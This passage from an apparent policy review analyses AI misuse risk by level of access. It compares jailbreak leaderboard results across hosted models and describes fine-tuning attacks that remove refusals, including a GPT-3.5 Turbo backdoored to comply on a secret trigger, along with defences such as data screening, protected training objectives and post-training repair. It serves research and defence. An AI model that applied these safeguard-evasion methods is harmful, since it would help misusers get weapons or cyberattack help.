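As evidence, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This is good evidence that people get around restrictions when they want chips or a convenient chatbot. It is weaker evidence about misuse, because restrictions on dangerous models are not aimed at office workers who break company policy. A malicious amateur who needs a model's help may also be bad at getting illicit access to it.

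The point about dependence applies even if nobody misuses a model. ORF Middle East (2026), a think tank, argues that Anthropic's Mythos and the White House's intervention are turning access to the leading models into a question of sovereignty. It recommends that middle powers make sure they can leave a supplier. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises a domestic version of the concern, that a government could use model reviews and export controls to discipline companies it considers disobedient.

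Publishing weights is only a partial remedy. Kapoor and colleagues say open models have the benefit of letting more people decide what a model should and shouldn't do, instead of leaving that to a closed developer. But they don't expect open models to do much about the concentration of power in chips and computing, and anyone who downloads a model needs both. Gomes's own solution also restricts access, but through chips that would log large training runs, tie the most capable models to verified installations and check in periodically with an authority. Gomes admits that older chips would remain outside the system for years.

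The access view does not imply that designers should control their models without oversight. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call misuse by designers the most straightforward scenario. They are unsure whether publishing the weights of powerful models would raise or lower the overall risk, because publication gives more people the chance to misuse the models but also spreads power and helps independent safety researchers. They are more confident about measures such as liability for harm and mandatory risk assessments by outsiders with comprehensive access. Those assessments would reduce designers' power by giving more access to a few people whose job is to check on them, without giving everyone the weights.

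### The questions that divide the sides

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much freedom to give up for safety. Many of the rest turn on facts:

- How far can a person get with prompts alone? If almost anyone can jailbreak the best models, or has no need to, higher levels of access add little to the risk.
- Does retraining a hosted model amount to having its weights? The access view needs data screening, filters and account bans to make a substantial difference.
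- What can people do with a model's activations that they couldn't do by prompting or retraining it? If the answer is very little, representation engineering hardly needs a level of its own.
- Can a developer make possession safe, so that a model stays harmless even when a hostile person holds the weights and can retrain it? The case against open weights would then be much weaker.
- Do the results of access spread? One skilled downloader might publish a safeguard-removed model, a copy altered so that it no longer refuses, for thousands of less skilled people to use. A company might also reproduce a closed model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger one's outputs. In either case, what someone can do to the original model is a poor guide to what they can get hold of.
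- Does vetting work? Restricting a model to trusted people helps only if someone can tell who they are and keep checking, and this applies to the developer's own staff as much as to its customers.

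## What a person can do with prompts alone

In the invented example earlier, chat users outnumbered fine-tuning customers a thousand to one but succeeded only 2% of the time. The amount of misuse this largest group could cause in practice depends on its real success rate. In tests from 2026, that rate ranged from almost zero to almost 100%, depending on whose model the person tried to misuse and how.

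### Why jailbreaks exist

Safety training usually leaves a model's knowledge of poisons and malware in place, and most of its other training rewards following instructions. A person using a jailbreak seeks the same harmful answer but changes the input until the model complies instead of refusing. A developer can train the model to refuse more readily, but then it also refuses toxicologists and security engineers who have good reasons to ask.

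The number of possible inputs makes this worse. Developers train refusals on examples and hope the model will generalise to everything else people might type. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from published research, code repositories and online communities. Even after excluding combinations that made no sense and methods that adapt to the model's replies, they had more than 100 million distinct attacks. Trying each one once on a single harmful request would take almost four months at ten attempts per second.

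A developer can train on a sample of these attacks, but an attacker needs only one that the sample missed.

### Safeguards around a hosted model

On a hosted model, a jailbreak that gets past the safety training may still fail, because a prompt-only user cannot switch off the developer's other checks. If innocent wording gets a request past the input filter, the output filter can still catch the harmful answer. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and Timm and colleagues recommend screening that text as well. A user may get the model to disguise its final answer, but the reasoning may still be in plain words because it doesn't have to follow the user's style instructions. Some monitors check the model's activations for signs of dangerous output. Developers also review accounts and ban users.

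These layers help most when they fail on different inputs. Suppose, for illustration, that three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If the same disguises work against all three, one attack in ten gets through, the same as with a single layer.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes blocking safeguards and monitoring as parts of a layered defence. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now monitors its models across most internal and external uses.

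The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness applies to filters as well as to the model. Anthropic's published account of its cybersecurity filters for Claude Fable 5 describes sorting requests into four classes. The filters are meant to block the worst class, such as writing ransomware, and allow the most harmless, such as fixing a known flaw in one's own code. The hard cases involve things that both criminals and security professionals do, such as breaking into a system. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and who authorised it. A filter can't determine that from a prompt, so the company expects to block such requests until it has better ways to limit them to people it trusts.

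Anthropic also blocks many requests that are probably fine, so that it catches more of the harmful ones. It calls these probably fine requests the safety margin. Fable 5, which it brought back after a restriction in June 2026, has a wider margin than its earlier models. Protecting against misuse this way therefore restricts legitimate users too. The cybersecurity filters also don't cover scams that involve no malware, so they wouldn't help against much of the phishing that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about.

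### The price of a universal jailbreak

In the summer of 2026, Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks against the flagship hosted models of four companies: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They made 1,500 jailbreaks from their building blocks. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) assembled the other 500 using their judgement of what tends to work.

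The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions with little or no legitimate use, and the other half were less technical but more openly malicious. Outside experts reviewed the technical half and disagreed about some of the chemistry and explosives questions. Even there, every model refused almost all of the requests when the team asked without a jailbreak.

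Trying every jailbreak on every request would have cost too much, so each was first tried on eight requests per domain. Only those that worked on at least half moved on to a larger set, and then to all 72. Three automated graders checked whether each answer complied, was relevant, and contained enough harmful content. A jailbreak counted as universal in a domain if its answers passed all three checks on at least 75% of the requests.

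| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

The results in the expert column are arguably more worrying than the dollar figures. A single red-teamer put together combinations without tailoring them to Grok or Gemini. Of these, 77% were universal against Grok in at least one domain, and 46% were universal against Gemini.

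The costs are most useful for comparing models. They cover only what the team paid to query each model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, and leave out the attacker's time, the work of building the toolkit and the trouble of replacing any accounts the host closes. They also depend heavily on the method of calculation. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok's safeguards in the cyber domain. It also estimates that a single attacker would spend $206 to find one jailbreak and confirm that it was reliable if they screened out failures early, or $954 if they tested every candidate in full. Grok was the cheapest of the four models to break by every method the team used.

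The figure of $14,200 is a statistical lower bound on the cost of a random search, and a better search could cost less. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a thousand such combinations work. The team estimated the cost of the same search if working jailbreaks were that rare.

#### The results in biology

Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. Expert combinations produced ten against the previous version of Grok, but none against Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI may well have fixed something specific to biology, since the newer model did no better than its predecessor in the other four domains.

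However, the biology result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. When the team checked the automated graders against human judgements, the graders had missed a third of the successful jailbreak attempts in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% on average, which is below the 75% bar. They probably aren't spread that evenly, because the graders did pass those ten jailbreaks on the older Grok.

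#### What the test left out

Timm and colleagues tested only fixed attacks and excluded methods that query a model repeatedly and adjust the attack based on its replies. Those methods are expensive but tend to work better on well-defended models. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. So the zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rule out an easy break with well-known methods, but an expert might still jailbreak these models.

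The test also didn't measure how many legitimate requests each company blocks. A model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. Anthropic uses a wide safety margin, so some of Fable 5's advantage may have come from blocking harmless questions.

### Other ways to measure the same weakness

Two months before the leaderboard, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, through the company's hosted service, which gave them prompt-only access. The model refused every harmful request when they asked directly, but with any one of three jailbreaks it answered between 98% and 100% of them in every domain. A buyer who tested the model only with direct requests would have missed this weakness.

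The fastest of the three jailbreaks took the attacker about 15 minutes. Somebody had already posted it on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it still worked unchanged. It required only the ability to type a prompt. The other two took about 45 and 150 minutes and relied on settings available through an API. Struppek and colleagues judged that none of the three required advanced machine-learning expertise.

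The jailbroken DeepSeek model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, although earlier research had found that jailbroken models gave worse answers. Timm and colleagues also cite newer work in which this drop in quality disappears as models become more capable.

#### The chance that one attempt works

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, uses its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* to measure how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds against newer models. As of 2 December 2026, jailbreaks of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 1.4% of attempts to get help with chemical weapons and 2.9% of those about biological weapons. The rates for Google's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% and 6.2%.

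Because people can try again, these low success rates per attempt can still mean a fairly high success rate per determined person. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success on a chemical-weapons request after about 49 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra, or 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker may learn from failures or keep repeating something that will never work. The host may also close the account before any attempt succeeds.

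Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break anonymous models for prizes. In the one that ended on 27 November, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan reports that 1,179 of 4,508 participants achieved at least one break, and that these people averaged more than 130 each. Skill and persistence seem to matter a lot even when everyone has the same access.

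#### Hours of expert work

For one category of harmful requests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours for a universal jailbreak. AISI had still found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested by December 2025.

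According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026), the institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of what was then the newest ChatGPT. The article doesn't say whether the method would have worked on most other hacking requests. If not, a universal jailbreak would have taken longer to find.

These times also vary between companies and between topics. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk, the head of the institute's red team said that the latest models took about 30 minutes to break for some providers and about five hours for others, but that requests companies had put less effort into guarding against took about ten minutes. This is why a model can do well in its developer's safety report and still appear in screenshots saying something vile days after release.

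#### Why the scores don't line up

It is tempting to put all these results into one ranking, but they measure different things.

| Test | What it measures | Who or what attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | Spending on queries per universal jailbreak | Software that recombines known methods | $58 for Grok 4.5 |
| Struppek and colleagues | Share of harmful requests answered | Researchers with three chosen jailbreaks | 98–100% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
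| Gray Swan | Chance that one attempt succeeds | A set of jailbreak attacks | 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons |
| AISI | Expert time needed | A specialist team | From minutes to several hours between model generations |

DeepSeek's 98% and GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% can't be compared directly. DeepSeek's figure is the success rate of jailbreaks that the researchers had already selected because they worked, while Astra's is an average over many attacks, including ineffective ones. Selecting attacks makes a large difference against Grok. Only about 6% of the random combinations were universal against it, but someone who has found one can get answers to at least three quarters of the test requests in a domain.

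The length of the conversation also affects how often attacks succeed. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) compared attacks that use a single message with attacks spread over several. Depending on the model, the success rate of the multi-message attacks ranged from 35 percentage points lower to 55 points higher.

Test results also depend on which safeguards were switched on. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those include, and runs open-weight models locally without filters. This realistically reflects what a motivated attacker would face, but a closed model can then score higher than an open one even if its safety training is no better. The index also gives credit for answering harmless requests, so a low score can mean either that a model is easy to misuse or that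 it refuses too much.

### How bad is a given jailbreak?

None of these tests measures how much harm a jailbreak could do. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct or gave an attacker anything new, and they counted all 63 of their universal jailbreaks against Grok equally.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, proposed a scale for grading jailbreaks by severity. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likens it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. Anthropic had already published an early draft of such a scale for cyberattacks, developed with its partners in Project Glasswing. It scores a jailbreak on four factors:

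- **Capability gained:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of use:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find the jailbreak or get it from someone else.

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the formula has underestimated the danger, but they can't lower it. Capability gained is scored first, and if a jailbreak scores zero there, grading stops and the level is 0, however broad or easy to use the jailbreak is.

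The first and third factors are easy to confuse because both involve skill. Capability gained is about whether the answers would help an expert hacker or only a beginner, while ease of use is about how much skill with language models the attacker needs. A jailbreak might take months of specialist work to reproduce and still give expert attackers something they couldn't have got any other way.

#### The same jailbreak in 2021 and today

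Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model just before then and used it to find the flaw, and no other tool could find it, they would have had a way into a vast number of systems that nobody knew to defend. Anthropic would rate that jailbreak as serious.

If somebody used the same jailbreak today and got the same answer from the model, they would gain no capability, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. The severity would therefore be zero too. A test that counted successful jailbreaks would score this case the same as the earlier one.

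This applies the marginal-risk argument of Kapoor and colleagues to a single jailbreak, and it has the same difficulty of choosing what to compare with. Anthropic compares partly with other widely available models. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of the well-guarded model counts as less severe, because attackers could have got the same help elsewhere. This correctly measures what the jailbreak adds, but if every company reasons this way, each can excuse its own weak safeguards by pointing to everyone else's.

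Who grades a jailbreak's severity also matters. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers dispute how severe reported jailbreaks are and decide on their own when to fix them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which reports jailbreaks to these companies, so this is one side of the argument. A shared severity scale would at least let both sides argue in the same terms, though developers could still score their own products generously.

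### Who gets through, and on whose model

A person who asks directly for help with a weapon will usually be refused, even by a model as weakly guarded as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In May 2026, a person willing to spend fifteen minutes looking for a published jailbreak could get almost anything out of that model. Someone with a toolkit like FAR.AI's and a few hundred dollars could find a reliable jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro in most of the dangerous domains. The same effort failed against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence suggests that jailbreaking the best-defended models takes specialists who work for hours or build their own automated attacks. That rules out most chat users, but not a competent criminal group or a government.

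Timm and colleagues attribute the difference between developers mainly to investment. Anthropic put a new kind of filter on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent with several layers of defence two months later, and both have been improving these systems since. The team infers this without access to the companies' internal information, but other evidence fits. Gleave notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way for outsiders to report jailbreaks. FAR.AI also took most of the components of its attacks from public sources, so a company that kept up with published attacks had a good chance of passing. FAR.AI says every weakness it found already has a known defence, which suggests that Google and SpaceXAI could have done much better without new research.

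A misuser can choose a model with weaker safeguards. FAR.AI's researchers did the same when they jailbroke DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write harmful test requests. Strong safeguards on Fable 5 therefore mainly limit misuse of capabilities that more weakly guarded models lack.

Prompt-only access is therefore hard to place on a ranking of risk. In the invented example, 100 malicious chat users with a 2% chance of success did 2 units of harm, while insiders did 10. If the chat users' chance of success rose above 10%, they would do more harm than the insiders. At the 98% that Struppek and colleagues measured on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, they would do 98 units, almost as much as if the developer had given all of them the weights.

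## Whether a fine-tuning API amounts to having the weights

In the invented example, fine-tuning customers had a 90% chance of success, compared with 2% for chat users. Tests on OpenAI's service in 2023 produced a figure close to 90%. Whether that figure still holds depends largely on the provider, because customers without the weights must rely on the provider to run the training.

### A training job from upload to deployment

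According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a customer must upload at least ten examples and should start with 50. The provider may screen the file and reject it if it looks harmful. Otherwise, the provider trains a copy of the model on the examples.

OpenAI tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it. The test covers 13 categories, including threats, sexual content, propaganda and advice on illegal acts, and each category has its own pass mark. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category failed. This helps honest customers fix their data, but it also lets dishonest ones learn what the test detected. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), the company keeps running automated safety evaluations on tuned models after deployment and monitors how customers use them.

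### What the training changes

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the customer's example answers, given the prompt and the part of the answer that comes before it. For a prompt x and an example answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the trainer adjusts the weights to make this sum as small as possible:

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The trainer adds up the loss over all the examples. A token to which the model assigns probability 0.9 contributes about 0.1 to the loss, while a token with probability 0.001 contributes about 6.9. Training therefore pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

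The formula has no term for safety. If the file contains an answer to a question the model would have refused, training makes that answer more likely, just as it would teach the model a sarcastic tone.

### Why a small update can undo refusals

Developers use thousands or even millions of examples in safety training, so it is odd that a handful could reverse it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) suggest this is possible because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply.

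Researchers gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of the model from before safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but when the researchers forced its replies to begin with a short refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%. That version had already learned from ordinary writing that text which starts with a refusal rarely goes on to give instructions. Safety training can therefore produce good results on a standard test by teaching the model little more than how to begin its reply.

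Qi and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the two versions assigned to each token of harmful answers. These differed a lot at the first few tokens and much less after that. Once a harmful answer had started, the safety-trained models they tested continued it more than half the time.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that safety training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.0001 and leaves the other tokens' probabilities unchanged. The model then looks thoroughly protected because the whole answer is 5,000 times less likely, but an update that restores the first token's probability undoes that reduction.

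Safety training ends up this shallow because of how developers do it. People who write example refusals refuse from the first word, since it would be strange to start explaining something dangerous and then stop. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only what the model writes. A model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer, so the training can rarely penalise continuing one.

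Retraining on harmful answers quickly undoes safety training because the loss is largest at the tokens that safety training made unlikely. When Qi and colleagues retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and later research suggests that safety training doesn't have to be so shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a new staged method with standard direct preference optimisation on three models. In total, the staged method suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers about three times as strongly. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of standard training has usually faded, it still suppressed them 2.7 times as strongly.

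Training a model to return to refusing partway through a harmful answer helps most against jailbreaks that get past the opening of a reply. How much it helps against fine-tuning is less clear. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat this way, the new model lost less of its safety than the original after fine-tuning on harmless data, but it was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data.

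### The 2023 experiments

Stanford's 2024 policy brief took the view that a fine-tuning API is close in risk to an open model. That view rests on earlier experiments by some of the people who wrote the brief. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7B-Chat on downloaded weights. On OpenAI's service, they controlled only one training setting, the number of passes through the data.

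They then gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, based on what OpenAI and Meta prohibit in their usage policies. GPT-4 scored each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that got a 5, before and after retraining.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the API | Llama-2-7B-Chat, with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ten openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
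| Ten examples with no openly harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a harmless public dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, a harmless public dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Retraining GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. A customer needed an account, a small file and little technical skill, whereas someone with the weights would have had to supply their own hardware and expertise. In the hands of an unskilled misuser, the API was arguably more dangerous than the weights.

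The harmless datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, contain ordinary instructions and answers that developers used to make models more helpful. A business that retrained a model on data like this could have weakened its refusals without knowing it. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may partly forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may make it less harmless.

OpenAI's screening flagged none of the openly harmful data at the time. This was partly because of how strict OpenAI chose to be, since GPT-4 flagged all 100 harmful examples the team showed it. But GPT-4 flagged none of the ten examples in the second row, which did almost as much damage. A provider can keep out openly harmful data by reading it carefully, but that doesn't guarantee a safe model.

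Providers have since added or tightened their checks. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found that paying customers could still use guarded commercial services to get models without working safeguards, at an average cost of about $50 per training job.

### Defences that need control of the training

A provider can do more than read the customer's file, because it also runs the training. Qi and colleagues used this to test a different training objective, one that protects the opening tokens. For each token, the training compares the probability that the retrained model gives it with the probability from the original model. If r is the first probability divided by the second, the usual push on that token is multiplied by

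2 / (1 + r^β)

where β sets how strictly to hold the model to its original behavior. At the start r is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and training proceeds as normal. Suppose the retrained model has become ten times as likely as the original to produce some token. With β at 2, the value used for the second to fifth tokens, the multiplier falls to about 0.02 and training on that token almost stops. With β at 0.1, the value for everything after the fifth token, it is still about 0.89. The customer can therefore change most of the reply, but not how it begins.

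After ordinary training on harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 88.9% of harmful requests, compared with 4.6% after training with the protected objective. For Google's Gemma, the figures were 81.6% and 1.9%. The protected objective made little difference to honest customers in most tests. The models learned to summarise conversations and write database queries almost as well as with ordinary training, though Llama-2's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

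#### Repair after training

A provider can also let the customer's training run as usual and then restore the model's refusals. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *Safety at One Shot* by training for ten passes on a single, carefully selected example of a harmful question and a refusal. The table shows how many harmful requests three open-weight models answered at each stage.

| Model | Original | After training on 100 harmful examples | After repair |
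|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

All three models ended up somewhat safer than they started. The repair took one or two minutes of computing time in the main test and had almost no effect on the skills the customer had paid for. Zhang and colleagues explain that harmful and safe training change the weights in nearly opposite directions, and that the safe changes lie along only a few dimensions, so a small correction can cancel a lot of damage.

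They also tested GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service. Retraining on harmless database queries raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 0% to 12.4%. Repair with ten examples, the fewest the service accepts, brought it back to 0%. This is encouraging for honest customers but much weaker evidence about dishonest ones, because the results for deliberately harmful data come from small open-weight models.

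The repair works for much the same reason as the attack. If a few examples can remove a model's refusals and a few more can restore them, whether the model refuses depends mostly on who trained it last. On a hosted service, the provider can always be the last to train it, but would have to repeat the repair after every fine-tuning job because OpenAI's customers can submit an already tuned model for further training. Someone who holds the weights has no reason to run the repair and can undo it if somebody else has.

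#### Checks on the finished model

OpenAI's test in 13 categories measures how a model behaves, so it can catch damage that nobody could have seen in the training data, but it can miss a model that behaves well only during the test. In 2023 Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to drop its refusals when a prompt contained a secret trigger. It gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of ordinary test requests and to 63.3% of those with the trigger. An examiner who didn't know the trigger would have thought the model was nearly as safe as the original.

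Repair is useful here because the provider doesn't have to find the trigger. When Zhang and colleagues repaired a Llama 3 model that had a hidden trigger, the share of harmful requests it answered with the trigger present fell from 92.7% to 0%. On Mistral, the same repair left that share at 18.2%.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) proposes a more thorough inspection. Before the customer can use the fine-tuned model, an AI agent examines the training data, questions the model from before and after training, and runs tests that it designs for the case. The agent can compare the data with the change it caused, which an outside tester normally can't do.

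The paper also requires that such checks not disrupt legitimate customers, which is difficult. Suppose customers submit 100,000 training jobs, of which 100 are malicious, and an audit catches 90% of the malicious jobs but wrongly flags 1% of the others (these figures are invented). The audit would flag 90 malicious jobs and 999 innocent ones, so a provider that banned every flagged customer would mostly ban honest ones. Blocking the tuned model is easier to justify, because a model that no longer refuses harmful requests is unsafe to deploy whatever the customer intended.

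None of these defences is likely to be enough alone. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorted attacks and defences by whether they apply before, during or after training, and tested them against each other. A defence built for one stage rarely stopped an attack from another, and its success also depended on the model. The results also confirmed earlier findings that harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. A provider would be taking a risk by relying on the best result from a single paper, but it can at least combine several defences.

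### The API and the weights compared

| Control | Fine-tuning API | Holding the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The provider can screen and reject it | Nobody else sees it |
| Training objective | The provider sets it, or offers a choice | The holder chooses freely |
| Test of the result | The provider can run one and block the model | The holder can skip it |
| Filters during use | The provider can keep them running | The holder can leave them out |
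| Logs | The provider can link each request to an account | The holder decides whether to keep any |
| Withdrawal | The provider can delete the model or close the account | Nobody can recall a copy |

The strongest case for treating a fine-tuning API as equivalent to having the weights concerns the model's own refusals. In 2023, retraining removed most of them with either kind of access, and findings by Murphy and colleagues suggest this was still possible on commercial services in 2025. They conclude that a company releasing a model that customers can fine-tune should assume it is also releasing the model's "evil twin", equally capable and willing to do anything. They want companies to show before release that the model couldn't cause severe harm even if every safeguard failed.

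That is a sensible standard for deciding which models to offer, but almost every entry in the middle column of the table describes something the provider can do but may not. A provider that doesn't screen data, test models or filter answers gives its customers something close to the weights for as long as they keep their accounts. When Murphy and colleagues ran their tests, OpenAI and Amazon screened training data, but Google's Vertex AI service did not.

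The comparison changes when a provider uses all of these controls. A misuser then has to get harmful training past the screening, have its effects survive a protected objective or a repair, pass the final test, and ask for help without setting off a filter, all from an account that the provider can investigate. Researchers have shown that misusers can beat some of these layers, but the 2026 results on repair suggest that the provider also has ways to improve them with little effort. Stanford HAI said in its brief that closed models might eventually be better suited to such defences. It also warned that the defences could compromise customers' privacy, since a provider has to look at data to screen it.

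The clearest difference is that a provider can withdraw a hosted model, regardless of how well its filters work. The 2023 experiments removed the refusals from one hosted model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and one downloaded model, Llama-2. OpenAI scheduled all fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for shutdown on 23 October 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page, so a customer who had kept one without refusals would lose it then. Anyone who altered Llama-2 in the same way in 2023 can still run it and give copies to other people.

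Fine-tuning access and weights can also be "equivalent" only when they are for the same model. An API to a strong model could be more dangerous than the weights of a weak one if the provider's controls failed. Providers have limited this risk by offering mainly older or smaller models for fine-tuning.

A fine-tuning API therefore ranks well above prompt-only access and below having the weights. How far below depends on the provider, so we can infer little about the risk without knowing which controls are running. This partly supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who put fine-tuning customers in a similar position to designers. The comparison is fair with respect to how much a customer can change a model's behavior, but a customer, unlike a designer, has to get past someone else's checks.

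### What companies still offer

Fewer people have this level of access to OpenAI's models as the company winds down its self-serve fine-tuning platform, which closes to all new training jobs on 6 January 2027. OpenAI told developers by email that fewer customers need fine-tuning because newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better and "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" (quoted in Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, and in NeuralTrust's *Is fine-tuning cheaper than prompting?*). Neither the quoted passage nor OpenAI's notice about the closure mentions safety. OpenAI may have had other reasons, but it would be a mistake to cite the closure as evidence that the company considered fine-tuning too dangerous.

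OpenAI's own choices may have contributed to the fall in demand. OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists the models that customers could fine-tune: the GPT-4.1 family, GPT-4o for images, and o4-mini for reinforcement learning. The newest of these came out in April 2025. A customer who wanted OpenAI's best model in 2026 could only prompt it, even if fine-tuning would have been useful.

The closure reduces the opportunity for misuse, whatever the motive. Existing customers will soon lose their tuned models too, because OpenAI is retiring the base models. It scheduled o4-mini and the smallest GPT-4.1 model for shutdown in October 2026, and on 14 October it announced that GPT-4o and the rest of the GPT-4.1 family would follow on 14 January 2027, eight days after the last new training jobs. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model.

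Microsoft and Google have kept their fine-tuning services, and Google's customers can retrain a much newer model than OpenAI's customers can. Sawers reported that Anthropic's models were available for fine-tuning through Amazon's Bedrock service as of May 2026.

Developers can also retrain open-weight models, often by training a small set of added weights, which takes less computing power than retraining the whole model. A company that hosts this training can apply the same controls as OpenAI or Google, but it can't stop customers from downloading the original weights and training elsewhere.

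## What access to activations adds

Representation engineering is available to the fewest people of the three techniques that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung compare, because developers seldom let outsiders read or steer a model's activations. How much it adds to misuse risk depends on how steering can affect a model's refusals and how hard it is to get access to the activations.

### A trait as a direction

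At each layer, a large model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Just as two numbers can mark a point on a sheet of paper, these mark a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, called activation space. Many traits correspond roughly to a direction in that space. The further the activations lie in that direction, the more strongly the trait shows in what the model writes. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) cites work that found such directions for traits including truth, humour, sentiment and topic.

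Formality is a harmless example. Suppose a model represented each token with only two numbers, which averaged (3, 5) on formal letters and (3, 4) on casual messages. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (0, 1), which is the formality direction, v.

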